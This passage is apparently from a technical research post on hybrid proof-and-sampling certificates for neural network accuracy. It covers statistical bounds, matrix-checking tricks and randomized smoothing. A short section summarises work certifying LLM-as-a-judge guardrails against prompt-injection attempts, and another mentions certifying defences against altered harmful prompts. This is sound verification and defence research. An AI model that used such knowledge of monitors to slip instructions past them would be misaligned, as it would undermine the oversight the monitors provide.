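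The union bound holds even when the events are dependent, so it partly answers the question Gross raised about networks in which several paths share a matrix. The checker can use the same set of random inputs for every path, as long as the inputs are independent of one another. The limits for different paths may then tend to fail together, but the sum of their failure probabilities is still an upper bound on the probability that at least one fails.

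Dividing delta among several terms loosens the bounds only modestly. With three terms in the worked example, each would have a delta of one third of 1%, and a count of 12 in 20,000 would give a limit of about 0.00125 instead of 0.00114. With a hundred terms, the limit would be about 0.0015. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) describes a certificate that divides a probability of 0.025 among 3,200 units of a neural network. That certificate involves no sampling, and its probabilities concern random noise in the input, but the arithmetic is the same. Each unit needs an allowance of 4.47 standard deviations, only about twice what a single unit would need if it had the whole 0.025.

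The rates of large residuals also add up across paths. If three paths each have a large residual on up to 0.125% of inputs, then up to 0.375% of inputs could have one on some path, and the accuracy bound falls to about 0.966. With a hundred paths at 0.15% each, the total would be 15%. When all the measurements come from the same inputs, a simple way to avoid adding the rates is to count the inputs that have a large residual on at least one path. This single count gives a single limit, which can use the whole of delta. Measuring R at the output is simpler still, because it already combines the effects of every path.

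### Reading the guarantee

After rounding down, the finished statement in the worked example is "With 99% confidence over the draw of the samples, network f answers at least 96.88% of inputs from D correctly."

"Network f" means one particular set of weights. Further training would change the residual, so the old measurements would no longer apply. "Inputs from D" means inputs from the distribution that produced the samples, so the statement may not hold for other kinds of inputs.

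Part of the guarantee doesn't depend on the samples. The surrogate's margin exceeds 2t on at least 97% of inputs, and the model is right whenever the margin exceeds 2t and R is at most t. Both facts are as certain as any computer-assisted proof, provided the argument is valid and the program ran correctly. Gross and colleagues prove their theorems for exact numbers and leave the small gap caused by computer rounding to future work. In a hybrid certificate, the residuals measured by running the real network on the samples would include its rounding errors, but the proof about the surrogate would still need its own allowance for rounding.

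The 99% confidence applies only to the claim that R exceeds t on at most 0.114% of inputs. If the sample was unlucky and the true rate is higher, the facts about the surrogate are still true. The final bound might be too, since it assumes the worst possible overlap between large residuals and good margins. Researchers could publish a fully proved bound beside this one. For the Max-of-4 models, the quadratic proof guarantees an average accuracy of about 32% without sampling.

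Delta is separate from the model's error rate. In the example, delta is 1%, but the certificate allows the model to be wrong on up to 3.12% of inputs. Lowering delta doesn't make the model more reliable. With the same 12 large residuals, a delta of one in a million would give an accuracy bound of about 0.9681. A model that is wrong half the time could have a certificate with an equally small delta, and its accuracy bound would correctly be 50% or less.

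Other statistical guarantees also keep these two quantities separate. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) uses one number for the acceptable average loss and another for the chance that the procedure fails to achieve it. Hashemi and colleagues call their two numbers coverage, which concerns new inputs, and confidence, which concerns the samples. Some methods instead give a single probability that covers both the draw of the samples and the next input. This probability is an average over many sets of samples, so it doesn't directly measure how reliable the result from one particular set is.

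### Rare failures, and proofs for all inputs

"At least 96.88% of inputs" is a statement about an average, so we can't tell from it which inputs fail or how badly. At a million inputs a day, up to 31,200 answers could be wrong, and these could all concern the same subject. A bound on average loss has the same weakness, because an average of 0.01 is compatible with a loss of 10,000 on one input in a million.

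Filan raised this problem with Gross and suggested that people worried about rare disasters would want a worst-case guarantee, or a loss that counts severe failures much more heavily. Gross replied that compact proofs can adapt to this fairly easily. They divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each case, and combine the cases according to their weights. One can use the same strategy to give dangerous cases more weight, or to try to show that no bad input exists, although the resulting bounds may be much worse.

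The sampled part of a hybrid certificate is less flexible than the proved part. Researchers can give severe failures more weight in the loss, but they can't use random samples to show that a failure never happens. Even if none of 20,000 sampled inputs had a large residual, the 99% upper limit on the rate of large residuals would be about one input in 4,300.

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) define both kinds of guarantee in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, a paper on systems such as self-driving vehicles. The stronger guarantee is that the surrogate's prediction is within a fixed distance of the real system's result for every setting of the system. The weaker one is that this is true with at least a stated probability when the settings come from a given distribution. Fan and colleagues use the weaker guarantee because surrogates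 that meet the stronger one can be hard to obtain.

If a proof showed that R never exceeds t, the sampled term in the accuracy bound would be zero and the bound would hold with certainty. Anyone could also confirm that the model's answer on a particular input is right by checking that the surrogate's margin is above 2t. With the hybrid certificate in the example, the same check isn't conclusive, because up to one input in about 880 may have a residual above t. Someone trying to make the model fail could search for those inputs.

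## Which statistical bound fits, and how many samples does it need?

The choice of theorem in step 5 of the construction depends on what the checker records. If each sample gives only a yes or no, such as whether the residual exceeded the threshold t, the Clopper-Pearson limit fits best. If each sample gives a size and the certificate needs the average, the options are Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound, both of which require a proved range.

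### Three bounds

Suppose the checker measures the residual's size R on n independent inputs, and a proof shows that R always lies between 0 and b. Write x̄ for the average of the measurements and δ for delta. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. Multiplying by b gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

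E[R] ≤ x̄ + b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The allowance added to the sample average depends only on b, n and δ, not on how much the measurements vary. This makes it larger than necessary for residuals that are usually tiny compared with their worst case.

An older result, Bennett's inequality, gives a smaller allowance when the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is small, but it uses the true variance, which nobody knows. The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil uses the variance V of the sample instead:

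E[R] ≤ x̄ + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first added term depends on the variance and shrinks as 1/√n, while the second depends on the proved range and shrinks as 1/n. The 2 in ln(2/δ) appears because half of δ covers the chance that the sample variance is misleadingly low.

This bound is looser than Hoeffding's when residuals vary across the whole range, because its first term alone is slightly larger than Hoeffding's allowance. The checker should pick one bound before seeing the samples, or give each bound half of delta and report the lower of the two limits.

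If R exceeds t on k of the n samples, the Clopper-Pearson limit from the worked example is the rate p that solves

P(k or fewer large residuals in n draws, when the true rate is p) = δ.

*Lumos* (2025) describes the usual method for certifying language-model systems as drawing independent prompts from a stated distribution, counting the good responses and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same method to test decision-making systems trained by trial and error. It rejects the common interval based on the bell curve because that interval misses the true rate far too often when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a sample contains no failures, for instance, the bell-curve formula gives a margin of error of zero, however small the sample.

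For rare events, the choice of bound matters a lot. In the worked example, 12 of 20,000 samples had large residuals, and the Clopper-Pearson limit was 0.114%. The empirical Bernstein bound would give about 0.18%, and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.13%.

### Why an average needs a proved range

The first two formulas need the limit b. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that no method can give a useful bound on an average from a finite sample without some restriction on the distribution.

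The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) compares two distributions that are hard to tell apart by sampling. Suppose network A has a residual of 0.1 on every input. Network B is the same, except that one input in ten million has a residual of ten billion. The average residual is 0.1 for A and about 1,000 for B. A sample of 10,000 inputs misses B's rare input at least 99.9% of the time, and the measurements are then identical to A's.

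A method with 99% confidence must give B a limit of at least 1,000 in 99% of samples. Because samples rarely distinguish the two networks, it must also give A a limit of at least 1,000 in at least 98.9% of samples. The same argument holds if B's rare residual is a million or any other size, so no finite limit for A is safe.

Deciding during sampling how many samples to take doesn't help, because the theorem covers those methods too, as *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) points out. The sample variance doesn't help either, because it is zero in nearly every sample from B. A bell-curve interval would then put the average at exactly 0.1.

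According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), the usual ways around the theorem are to assume a limit on the values, a limit on the variance, or a rule for how quickly large values become rare. In *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, Romano and Wolf (2000) wanted intervals that hold for every sample size, and worked with quantities between 0 and 1. Anyone who uses one of these conditions for a trained network has to prove that it holds, because the samples can't establish it.

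A hybrid certificate for average loss therefore needs a proven limit even for the part of the network that nobody understands. A loose worst-case limit from a compact proof is enough.

Researchers can also impose a limit by changing the model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) does this for log-loss, which has no maximum, by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of size v, no answer then has a probability below α/v, so the loss never exceeds ln(v/α). If v is 50,000 and α is 1%, the maximum is 15.4, and the mixing raises the loss on any input by at most about 0.01. If researchers alter both f and g this way, the difference between their losses lies between −15.4 and 15.4, whatever the weights are. But the certificate then applies to the altered model, so people would have to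 use that model.

### What a loose range costs

For the noise in the Max-of-4 attention table, the cheapest proof gave a limit of 97, although the real noise never exceeds 1.85. As an illustration, suppose that R has a proved range of 97 and that 10,000 samples have a variance of 0.01. The variance is an assumed figure, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.1. With delta at 1%, the allowances are:

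Hoeffding: 97 · √(4.605 / 20,000) ≈ 1.47

Empirical Bernstein: √(2 · 0.01 · 5.298 / 10,000) + 7 · 97 · 5.298 / (3 · 9,999) ≈ 0.003 + 0.120 ≈ 0.12

The bound on log-loss adds twice the average residual to the surrogate's loss. Hoeffding's allowance would therefore raise the bound by 2.9, a large increase given that uniform guessing among 64 answers has a loss of 4.2. The empirical Bernstein allowance would raise it by 0.25. About 97% of that comes from the range term, so the looseness of the proof matters far more than the variation in the residuals.

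A tighter proof makes both allowances smaller. The table uses as ranges several of the proved limits on the attention noise, and keeps the other assumptions the same. The last two columns give the number of samples needed to reduce the allowance to 0.01.

| Proved range | Hoeffding allowance | Empirical Bernstein allowance | Samples needed, Hoeffding | Samples needed, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
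| 97 | 1.47 | 0.123 | 217 million | 132,000 |
| 10.7 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 2.6 million | 17,500 |
| 5.67 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 740,000 | 10,300 |
| 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 79,000 | 4,500 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples grows with the square of the range. With empirical Bernstein, it grows roughly in proportion to the range, as long as the range term dominates. Using more computation on the proof to reduce the range from 97 to 5.67 would save more than 120,000 samples. This is part of the trade-off between proof length, sample size and tightness that Gross wanted to see, though only for a single residual with an assumed variance.

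Tightening the proof further would help little. With 10,000 samples, the variance term exceeds the range term once the range falls below about 2.6. To get a range of 1.85, the checker would have to multiply out all four matrices, which would give every entry of the noise without sampling.

### When the sample contains no failures

If R exceeds t on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent samples all stay below t is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the Clopper-Pearson limit for a clean sample:

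p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so n clean samples bound the failure rate at about 3/n. Ten thousand clean samples rule out rates above 0.03%. Showing that large residuals occur on fewer than one input in a million takes about three million clean samples, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. If one large residual turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim at 95% confidence needs about 4.7 million samples.

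Increasing confidence takes comparatively few extra samples. Reducing delta from 5% to one in a million raises the multiplier from 3 to only 13.8. The number of possible inputs doesn't affect the required sample size, so the calculation is the same for lists of four numbers and lists of twenty. But plain sampling needs many more samples to certify a much lower failure rate, which is one reason to use information from inside the network.

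Drawing this many samples is practical for a small network but takes a lot of compute for a large one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a defence meant to recognise harmful prompts even after someone has altered them. It uses a million random samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full tests took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so a joint 99% guarantee for all 50 would need a delta of 0.02% for each.

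Certification also takes many samples when the true rate is close to the limit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tries to certify when a model may answer by itself instead of passing a question on. One model answered 99.8% of school science questions, and 8.1% of its answers in the test data were wrong. The method certified this model for a maximum error rate of 20% but couldn't certify any model for 10%. With a single threshold and 99% confidence, telling an error rate of 8.1% from one of 10% takes more than a thousand questions, and testing several thresholds takes more. In a hybrid certificate, the threshold t should therefore keep the expected rate of large residuals some distance below the highest rate that would still give a useful bound.

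### Choosing the surrogate on the same samples

Step 5 requires fresh samples because, when researchers pick a surrogate for its small residuals on certain inputs, those residuals are probably small partly by luck.

The simplest remedy is to split the data, using one part to find the surrogate and the other to bound its residual. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, apply this to tests of robots and self-driving systems. They train a surrogate to predict real-world results from simulations, old records and some of the real tests. They then measure its errors on the remaining real tests and use those errors to correct its predictions. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, but it is less precise when the surrogate's errors vary more.

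If a hybrid certificate's surrogate comes entirely from the network's weights, as it does for the Max-of-4 models, the samples don't need to be split. They must still be separate from the network's training data, because the network may behave unusually well on inputs it was trained on.

Alternatively, researchers can use the same data for both purposes and correct for the search. If they list m candidate surrogates in advance, they can replace δ with δ/m in the formulas. By the union bound, the limits then hold for all the candidates at once, including whichever looks best. In the example with a range of 97, twenty candidates would raise Hoeffding's allowance from 1.47 to 1.89, and a million would double it to 2.94.

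The correction becomes large when the surrogate has many adjustable numbers. A rank-one pattern for a 64-by-64 table takes 128 numbers. At 16 bits each, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible patterns, which would raise the allowance to about 26. Splitting the data works much better here, particularly because measuring R doesn't require labels.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues use both remedies in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026). Their guardrail is a language model that decides whether to block a message, and they look for instructions that keep its rate of missed attacks below a chosen limit. The first of their two methods uses training data to write 20 sets of instructions. It then uses separate data to compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on the missed-attack rate for each set, allotting one twentieth of delta to each bound.

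Their second method repeatedly improves the instructions in response to test results, so nobody can list the candidates in advance. It protects the held-out data by restricting the information the search receives about them. For each candidate, the method computes a limit from the training data and checks it against the held-out data. If the limit passes, the search receives only a pass result. Otherwise, the search may receive a rounded figure, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

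Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on attempts to slip malicious instructions to a model, with a delta of 10%. The first method found no certifiable instructions in four of the twelve settings, while the second found some in all twelve. Every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on fresh test data. Researchers who keep revising a surrogate after seeing its residuals could use the same kind of protection, though no compact proof is known to do this.

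### Stopping when the bound looks good

The formulas also assume that n is fixed in advance. If a checker instead recomputes the limit after every sample and stops as soon as it is low enough, each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Clopper-Pearson limits can change abruptly as samples accumulate. When failures are rare, the upper limit falls gradually while no failures appear and jumps when one does, so a checker who can choose when to stop will tend to stop just before a jump.

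Restarting the sampling is a version of the same mistake. If a large residual appears after 2.9 million clean samples, the checker can't discard that run and treat a new run of three million samples as the first.

If the checker plans only a few looks at the data, the union bound is enough. For example, ten looks can each use δ/10. For continuous monitoring, statisticians use confidence sequences, which are series of limits that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the checker can stop at any time and for any reason.

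One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine betting against each possible value v of the true average. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the residuals will tend to be smaller than v. After n samples, the bettor has

K = (1 + λ₁(v − R₁)) · (1 + λ₂(v − R₂)) · … · (1 + λₙ(v − Rₙ)),

where each stake λ is positive and depends only on earlier results. If v is the true average, every bet is fair, so the expected amount of money stays at 1. A standard theorem then says that the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With delta at 1%, the checker rules out any value of v against which the bettor has turned one unit into 100. The stakes must be small enough that no single residual can push the total below zero, so this method needs a proved range too.

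*CELEUS* (2026) uses such bets to evaluate language models on large sets of questions. A smaller model predicts how well the large one will do on each question, and the method corrects these predictions using the questions it has scored. To estimate error rates on a broad knowledge test with an interval of width 0.05, it needed a median of 3,242 scored questions out of 115,700, while a standard betting method without the smaller model needed 8,144. The smaller model is also a surrogate corrected by sampling, but there is no proof about how it behaves.

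In a simulated test in the same paper, an earlier method without these precautions, Cer-Eval, stopped sampling once its interval was narrow enough. Its intervals should have missed the true value at most 5% of the time, but they missed it 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. Cer-Eval also used the results collected so far to divide the questions into groups, so early stopping may not be the only cause.

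### Counting tokens as independent samples

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A document can supply thousands of residuals, one for each token, but these aren't independent. For example, if the surrogate is inaccurate on legal language, the residual may be large throughout a contract.

Suppose a checker takes 1,000 tokens from each of ten documents and uses n = 10,000 in Hoeffding's inequality. With a range of 97, this gives an allowance of 1.47. But if the residual depends almost entirely on the document, the sample effectively contains only ten independent measurements, and the correct allowance is about 47.

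The safest remedy is to draw whole documents independently and treat each document's average residual as one measurement. This average has the same proved range as the individual residuals, so the earlier formulas apply with n equal to the number of documents. Finzi and colleagues point out that treating each document as one sample makes it hard to prove anything about how a language model generalises from its training text, because the model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A hybrid certificate avoids this difficulty if researchers fix the network and the surrogate before drawing new documents.

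The other remedy is a martingale bound, which allows each measurement to depend on the earlier ones. It compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given all the preceding tokens. Each difference has an expected value of zero whatever tokens came before, so the differences tend to cancel even though the losses are dependent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses Azuma's inequality, the counterpart of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales. Finzi and colleagues improve on it with a bound that uses the observed variation, much as Maurer and Pontil do for independent samples.

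But martingale bounds of this kind limit only the average loss if each token were redrawn with the preceding text held fixed, so they don't cover new documents. The residual R depends only on the preceding text, because f and g score the possible next tokens from that text alone. Redrawing the next token therefore leaves R unchanged, and the bound would return the average residual that the checker had already measured. To cover new text, a hybrid certificate based on R needs independently drawn documents.

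## Can the checker supply the randomness itself?

A limit based on sampled documents depends on how the documents were collected. If the collection left out legal contracts, the 99% confidence doesn't apply to contracts. When the residual is a fixed object, such as a matrix of leftover weights, the checker can avoid this problem by testing the matrix with random numbers it generates itself. The resulting limit holds whatever inputs the model later receives, and delta is the chance that an unlucky draw of random numbers makes the limit wrong.

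Whoever supplied the weights must not be able to predict the random numbers, or they could hide a large error where the test would miss it. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* sets the same condition for a statistical test meant to withstand one corrupted patient record. The argument fails if an adversary can predict the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers.

Several checkers can also repeat a test with their own random numbers. If each run has a 1% chance of missing an error, two independent runs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both missing it. Checkers who reuse the same dataset don't get this benefit.

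### Sampling entries of the attention noise

Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the product of four matrices, and wondered whether this would require multiplying out the middle two in full. It doesn't, because the checker can multiply one row of the first matrix by the second and third matrices in turn, then take the dot product of the result with one column of the fourth. In a Max-of-4 model, one entry takes about 2,080 multiplications, compared with about 230,000 for the whole 64-by-64 table. Sampling 64 entries therefore takes more than half as many multiplications as computing the whole table, but the saving would be larger in a model with more possible inputs.

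The bigger difficulty is that 64 small entries prove very little about the largest entry in the table. If only one of the 4,096 entries is large, a random sample of 64 includes it with probability 1/64. To find it 99% of the time, the checker would have to compute 99% of the table. The sample does bound the number of large entries. If all 64 sampled entries are small, the Clopper-Pearson limit gives 99% confidence that at most 6.9% of the table is large, which still allows 284 large entries.

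Such a bound can help with accuracy if each entry affects few inputs. An entry for two different numbers matters only when one of them comes last in the list and the other appears earlier, which happens in about 0.07% of lists. The 64 entries that pair a number with itself matter more often, so the checker should compute all of them and sample from the rest. If 64 sampled entries were all small, up to about 280 large ones could remain, and these could affect a fifth of all lists. Lowering that limit to 1% of lists would require a sample of about 1,300 entries, all small, and computing them one at a time would take far more arithmetic than multiplying out the whole table.

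A limit on the largest entry needs a further assumption, for example that the entries follow a bell curve. The real noise looks roughly bell-shaped, and Gross and colleagues found that its largest entry averages about 1.1 across their 151 models. But Filan wanted to avoid this kind of assumption about the weights.

### Freivalds' check

Multiplying a matrix by a random vector tests all of its entries at once. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds used this to check matrix products. Suppose someone claims that AB = C for three n-by-n matrices. Checking this by multiplying A by B takes about n³ multiplications. In Freivalds' method, as Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) describe it in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, the checker fills a vector ω with random zeros and ones, then compares A(Bω) with Cω. This takes three matrix-vector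 products, or about 3n² multiplications.

The two results always agree if the claim is true, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if it is false. To see why, suppose AB − C has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. Row i of (AB − C)ω is that entry times ωⱼ, plus terms that don't involve ωⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of ωⱼ can make the total zero. With k independent vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

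The vector has to be random. A method without randomness compares row and column sums, which amounts to always using a vector of ones. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the correct matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps its columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). All the sums stay the same, so this method can never detect the fault. Freivalds' check detects it when the random vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which happens half the time.

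Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell curve. In exact arithmetic, a single vector then detects any error with probability 1. On a real computer, rounding can mask small errors, but larger ones are easier to detect.

Freivalds' check might reduce the work on the copying path, which Gross and colleagues had to multiply out in full. Whoever writes the proof could supply the finished table, and the checker could test it with random vectors. For a model with the same layout, 50,000 possible inputs and a width of 4,096, computing the table would take about 11 trillion multiplications. Testing it with 20 vectors would take about 60 billion, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong table. This calculation ignores rounding, which the checker would have to allow for by bounding the size of any discrepancy.

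### Bounding the size of a residual

A residual isn't zero, so the checker needs to know how large it is. The norm of a matrix B, written ‖B‖, is the most that B can stretch any vector, and it equals B's largest singular value. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, bound it with r random vectors, whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For any α above 1,

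‖B‖ ≤ α · √(2/π) · (the longest of Bω₁, …, Bωᵣ),

except with a probability of at most α⁻ʳ. With α = 10, two vectors give 99% confidence, and six reduce the chance of failure to one in a million.

The proof uses the direction that B stretches most. The component of ω in that direction is a random number g drawn from the standard bell curve, so Bω is at least |g| · ‖B‖ long. The bound can fail for one vector only if |g| is below √(π/2)/α. The bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), so this happens with probability at most 1/α. The final bound fails only if the bound fails for all r vectors.

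The checker can multiply ω by the four matrices one at a time, so it never has to multiply the matrices together. Each pass through all four takes 6,144 multiplications in a Max-of-4 model, and the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Gross told Filan that a proof with this rate of growth is potentially the shortest one could aim for.

Random vectors also detect the isolated large entry that entry sampling tends to miss. Suppose one entry is 100 and the rest are negligible. Each vector multiplies that entry by a number drawn from a bell curve, which falls within 0.1 of zero only 8% of the time. One vector therefore gives a result larger than 10 in magnitude 92% of the time, and two vectors both fail to do so less than 1% of the time.

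The bound is loose when B stretches many directions by similar amounts. A random vector ω typically has a component in each of them, so the length of Bω is typically much larger than the norm of B. If B stretches 32 directions equally, the length is about √32, or 5.7, times the norm, and the factor α · √(2/π) loosens the bound further.

In the team's main example model, the attention noise has a largest singular value, ‖B‖, of about 7.6. Two entries in the same row differ by at most √2 · ‖B‖, so a bound on the norm also bounds the spread. The table gives rough estimates at 99% confidence, except for its last row, which was measured. The estimates assume a typical entry of 0.3, roughly what bell-curve noise would have if its largest entry were 1.1.

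| Method | Multiplications | Bound on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random entries | 133,000 | none |
| 2 vectors, α = 10 | 12,000 | 220 |
| 7 vectors, α = 2 | 43,000 | 50 |
| 13 vectors, α = 2, each row separately | 80,000 | 18 |
| 2 vectors, α = 10, seven passes each | 86,000 | 18 |
| Multiply out all four matrices | 230,000 | 1.85 |

The row-by-row method applies the same formula to each row, treating it as a separate matrix. The same 13 vectors serve all 64 rows, and the union bound accounts for the chance that any row's limit is false. The seven-pass method uses power iteration, which Halko and colleagues recommend because they consider their basic estimate "somewhat crude". It sends each vector back and forth through the matrices, so the strongest direction increasingly dominates. Seven passes give an estimate of the seventh power of the norm, and taking the seventh root also makes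 the estimate less loose.

A spread of 18 is two to three steps, where a step is the gap between neighbouring numbers, compared with 14 steps for the worst-case proof that needs the least computation. But the row-by-row bound loosens roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of columns, so with 50,000 columns instead of 64, it could be another 28 times as loose. By comparison, the row rule's loss could reach a factor of about 260,000 in a model of width 4,096.

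As of December 2026, no known published compact proof uses random vectors in this way. Gross and colleagues' bounds for the attention noise are all deterministic.

### Why random vectors stop at nonlinear layers

These methods rely on linearity. A matrix's effects on a few directions determine its effect on any mixture of them, so a large entry will affect the result when the matrix is applied to a vector that mixes all the columns. A nonlinear layer lacks this property. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 100) outputs 900 when x is 1,000, but zero for practically every input drawn from a standard bell curve, so any number of random tests could miss the large output.

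The problem doesn't arise in the Max-of-4 models because the attention table is a product of matrices. The nonlinear step that turns attention scores into weights comes afterwards, and the existing proofs handle it. In a deeper network, the checker could test each linear part separately, but would need some other way to track the errors through the nonlinear layers between them.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* does this without randomness. It considers each feature's effect on a layer separately, then bounds the extra error that arises when several features reach the same neuron. Gross told Filan that checking the features in pairs takes about as much computation as running the network once for every pair.

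### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle nonlinear layers because it uses random noise to prove something about an altered model. The altered model adds noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common answer.

Let H(x) be the probability that the network gives a particular answer when we add bell-curve noise of variance 1 to each coordinate of x. If x′ is at a distance s from x, then

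H(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(H(x)) − s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For example, if an answer has a 99% probability at x, it has at least a 90.8% probability at any point within a distance of 1, and it remains the majority answer up to a distance of 2.3. The theorem holds for any network, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap too much for an answer to be common among one set and rare among the other.

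The checker estimates H(x) by drawing noise and computing a Clopper-Pearson limit. It chooses the noise distribution itself, so there is no doubt about how the noise was collected. But each certificate covers only inputs near one point, and it applies to the majority answer over noisy copies of the input, so people would have to use a model altered to return that answer.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to interpretability. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers look for circuits using a set of examples, called the concept dataset, but adding or replacing a few examples can change which circuit they find.

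For image models, the method deletes each example with a probability of 60% and runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. It does this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if the results show with enough confidence that the algorithm would include it more than 95% of the time, and excludes it if they show that the algorithm would leave it out more than 95% of the time. It makes no decision about the other components, but leaves them out as well.

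The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the 95% threshold and p is the 60% deletion rate. Suppose someone replaces one example. The method deletes that example in 60% of the random draws, so the replacement can only matter in the other 40%. It can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Two replacements could change the rate by 64 points, enough to lose the majority, so r is 1. Anani and colleagues describe this as a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision won't change. But the argument only shows that the majority won't change, so a new run on the edited dataset could find a rate below 95% and make no decision.

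The certified circuits were also more accurate in tests. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, they averaged 95% accuracy using 34% of the network's components, while circuits from the uncertified algorithm averaged 83% using 70%. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, the uncertified ones 60%, and the full network 7%. However, these tests run each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On three tasks for the language model GPT-2 Small, both kinds of circuit had perfect accuracy, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer connections.

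The guarantee depends heavily on the concept dataset. With r = 1, it doesn't cover a new set of photographs, and the theorem doesn't explain the better results measured on difficult images. Larger values of r require deleting more examples in each draw. Anani and colleagues reach r = 59 with larger datasets, but reaching that value at a threshold of 95% would mean deleting about 99% of the examples in each draw.

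A stable circuit can also be wrong, because an algorithm might make the same mistake on every subset. The method could help researchers choose a surrogate for a hybrid certificate, but they would still have to prove how well the surrogate performs and measure its residual.

### Proof and sampling on the same network

*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* directly compares a certificate that uses no samples with one based on noise that the checker draws. Its network has 18,273 parameters and looks for patterns in the errors of a medical risk model. The question is how many patients' records the network needs to detect a given pattern at least 95% of the time. Both certificates assume that the network's input is a fixed pattern plus bell-curve noise.

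The certificate without samples bounds every unit in the network by linear functions of the input. Since the noise follows a bell curve, each linear function of it does too, and a formula gives the exact probability that the function exceeds a given limit. Nothing has to be estimated, but the bounds loosen over ten layers. For five kinds of pattern, the certificate requires between 19 and 52 times as many patients as the network needs.

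The other certificate uses smoothing. The checker draws up to 100,000 noise samples at each of several signal strengths, computes Clopper-Pearson limits, and uses the smoothing theorem to cover the strengths in between. This certificate requires 1.02 to 1.03 times the true number of patients, and holds with at least 99.8% probability for each pattern. For one pattern, where simulations put the true number at 73, the smoothing certificate requires 75 patients and the certificate without samples requires 3,790.

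The smoothing certificate also contains a proof. Sampling can't cover an unlimited range of signal strengths, so a worst-case argument handles very strong signals, where even loose bounds are good enough. The certificate thus combines proof and sampling in one guarantee for a trained nonlinear network. But it divides the work by signal strength, whereas a hybrid certificate would use proof for the understood part of the network and sampling for the residual.

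The checker can generate the inputs here because a formula defines their distribution. The same is true of Max-of-4, where anyone can draw random lists of four numbers. In the medical case, the formula is only an approximation, because the real inputs approach a bell curve as the number of patients grows. No such formula exists for the text a language model will be given in use, so the checker still has to collect documents to measure residuals on it.

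## Is the residual noise, or structure nobody has found?

The limits described so far are equally valid whether the residual is pure noise or contains an undiscovered algorithm. The theorems require randomness only in how the checker draws the documents on which it measures the residual, or the vectors with which it tests a leftover matrix.

Whether the residual is noise or structure matters when someone combines errors measured separately. Suppose a model fails exactly when two of its parts both have a large residual, and each part has one on 1% of inputs. The model fails on 0.01% of inputs if the large residuals occur independently, but on 1% if they occur on the same inputs. Separate measurements give 1% for each part in both cases. Measuring both parts on the same inputs removes the need to assume independence, but a checker who tests weight matrices one at a time with random vectors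 has no shared inputs to compare.

The distinction also matters when someone extends a result to inputs outside the sampling distribution. Pure noise might stay about the same size on a new kind of text, but an unrecognised feature could be inactive throughout the sample and large on the new text.

### Presuming independence

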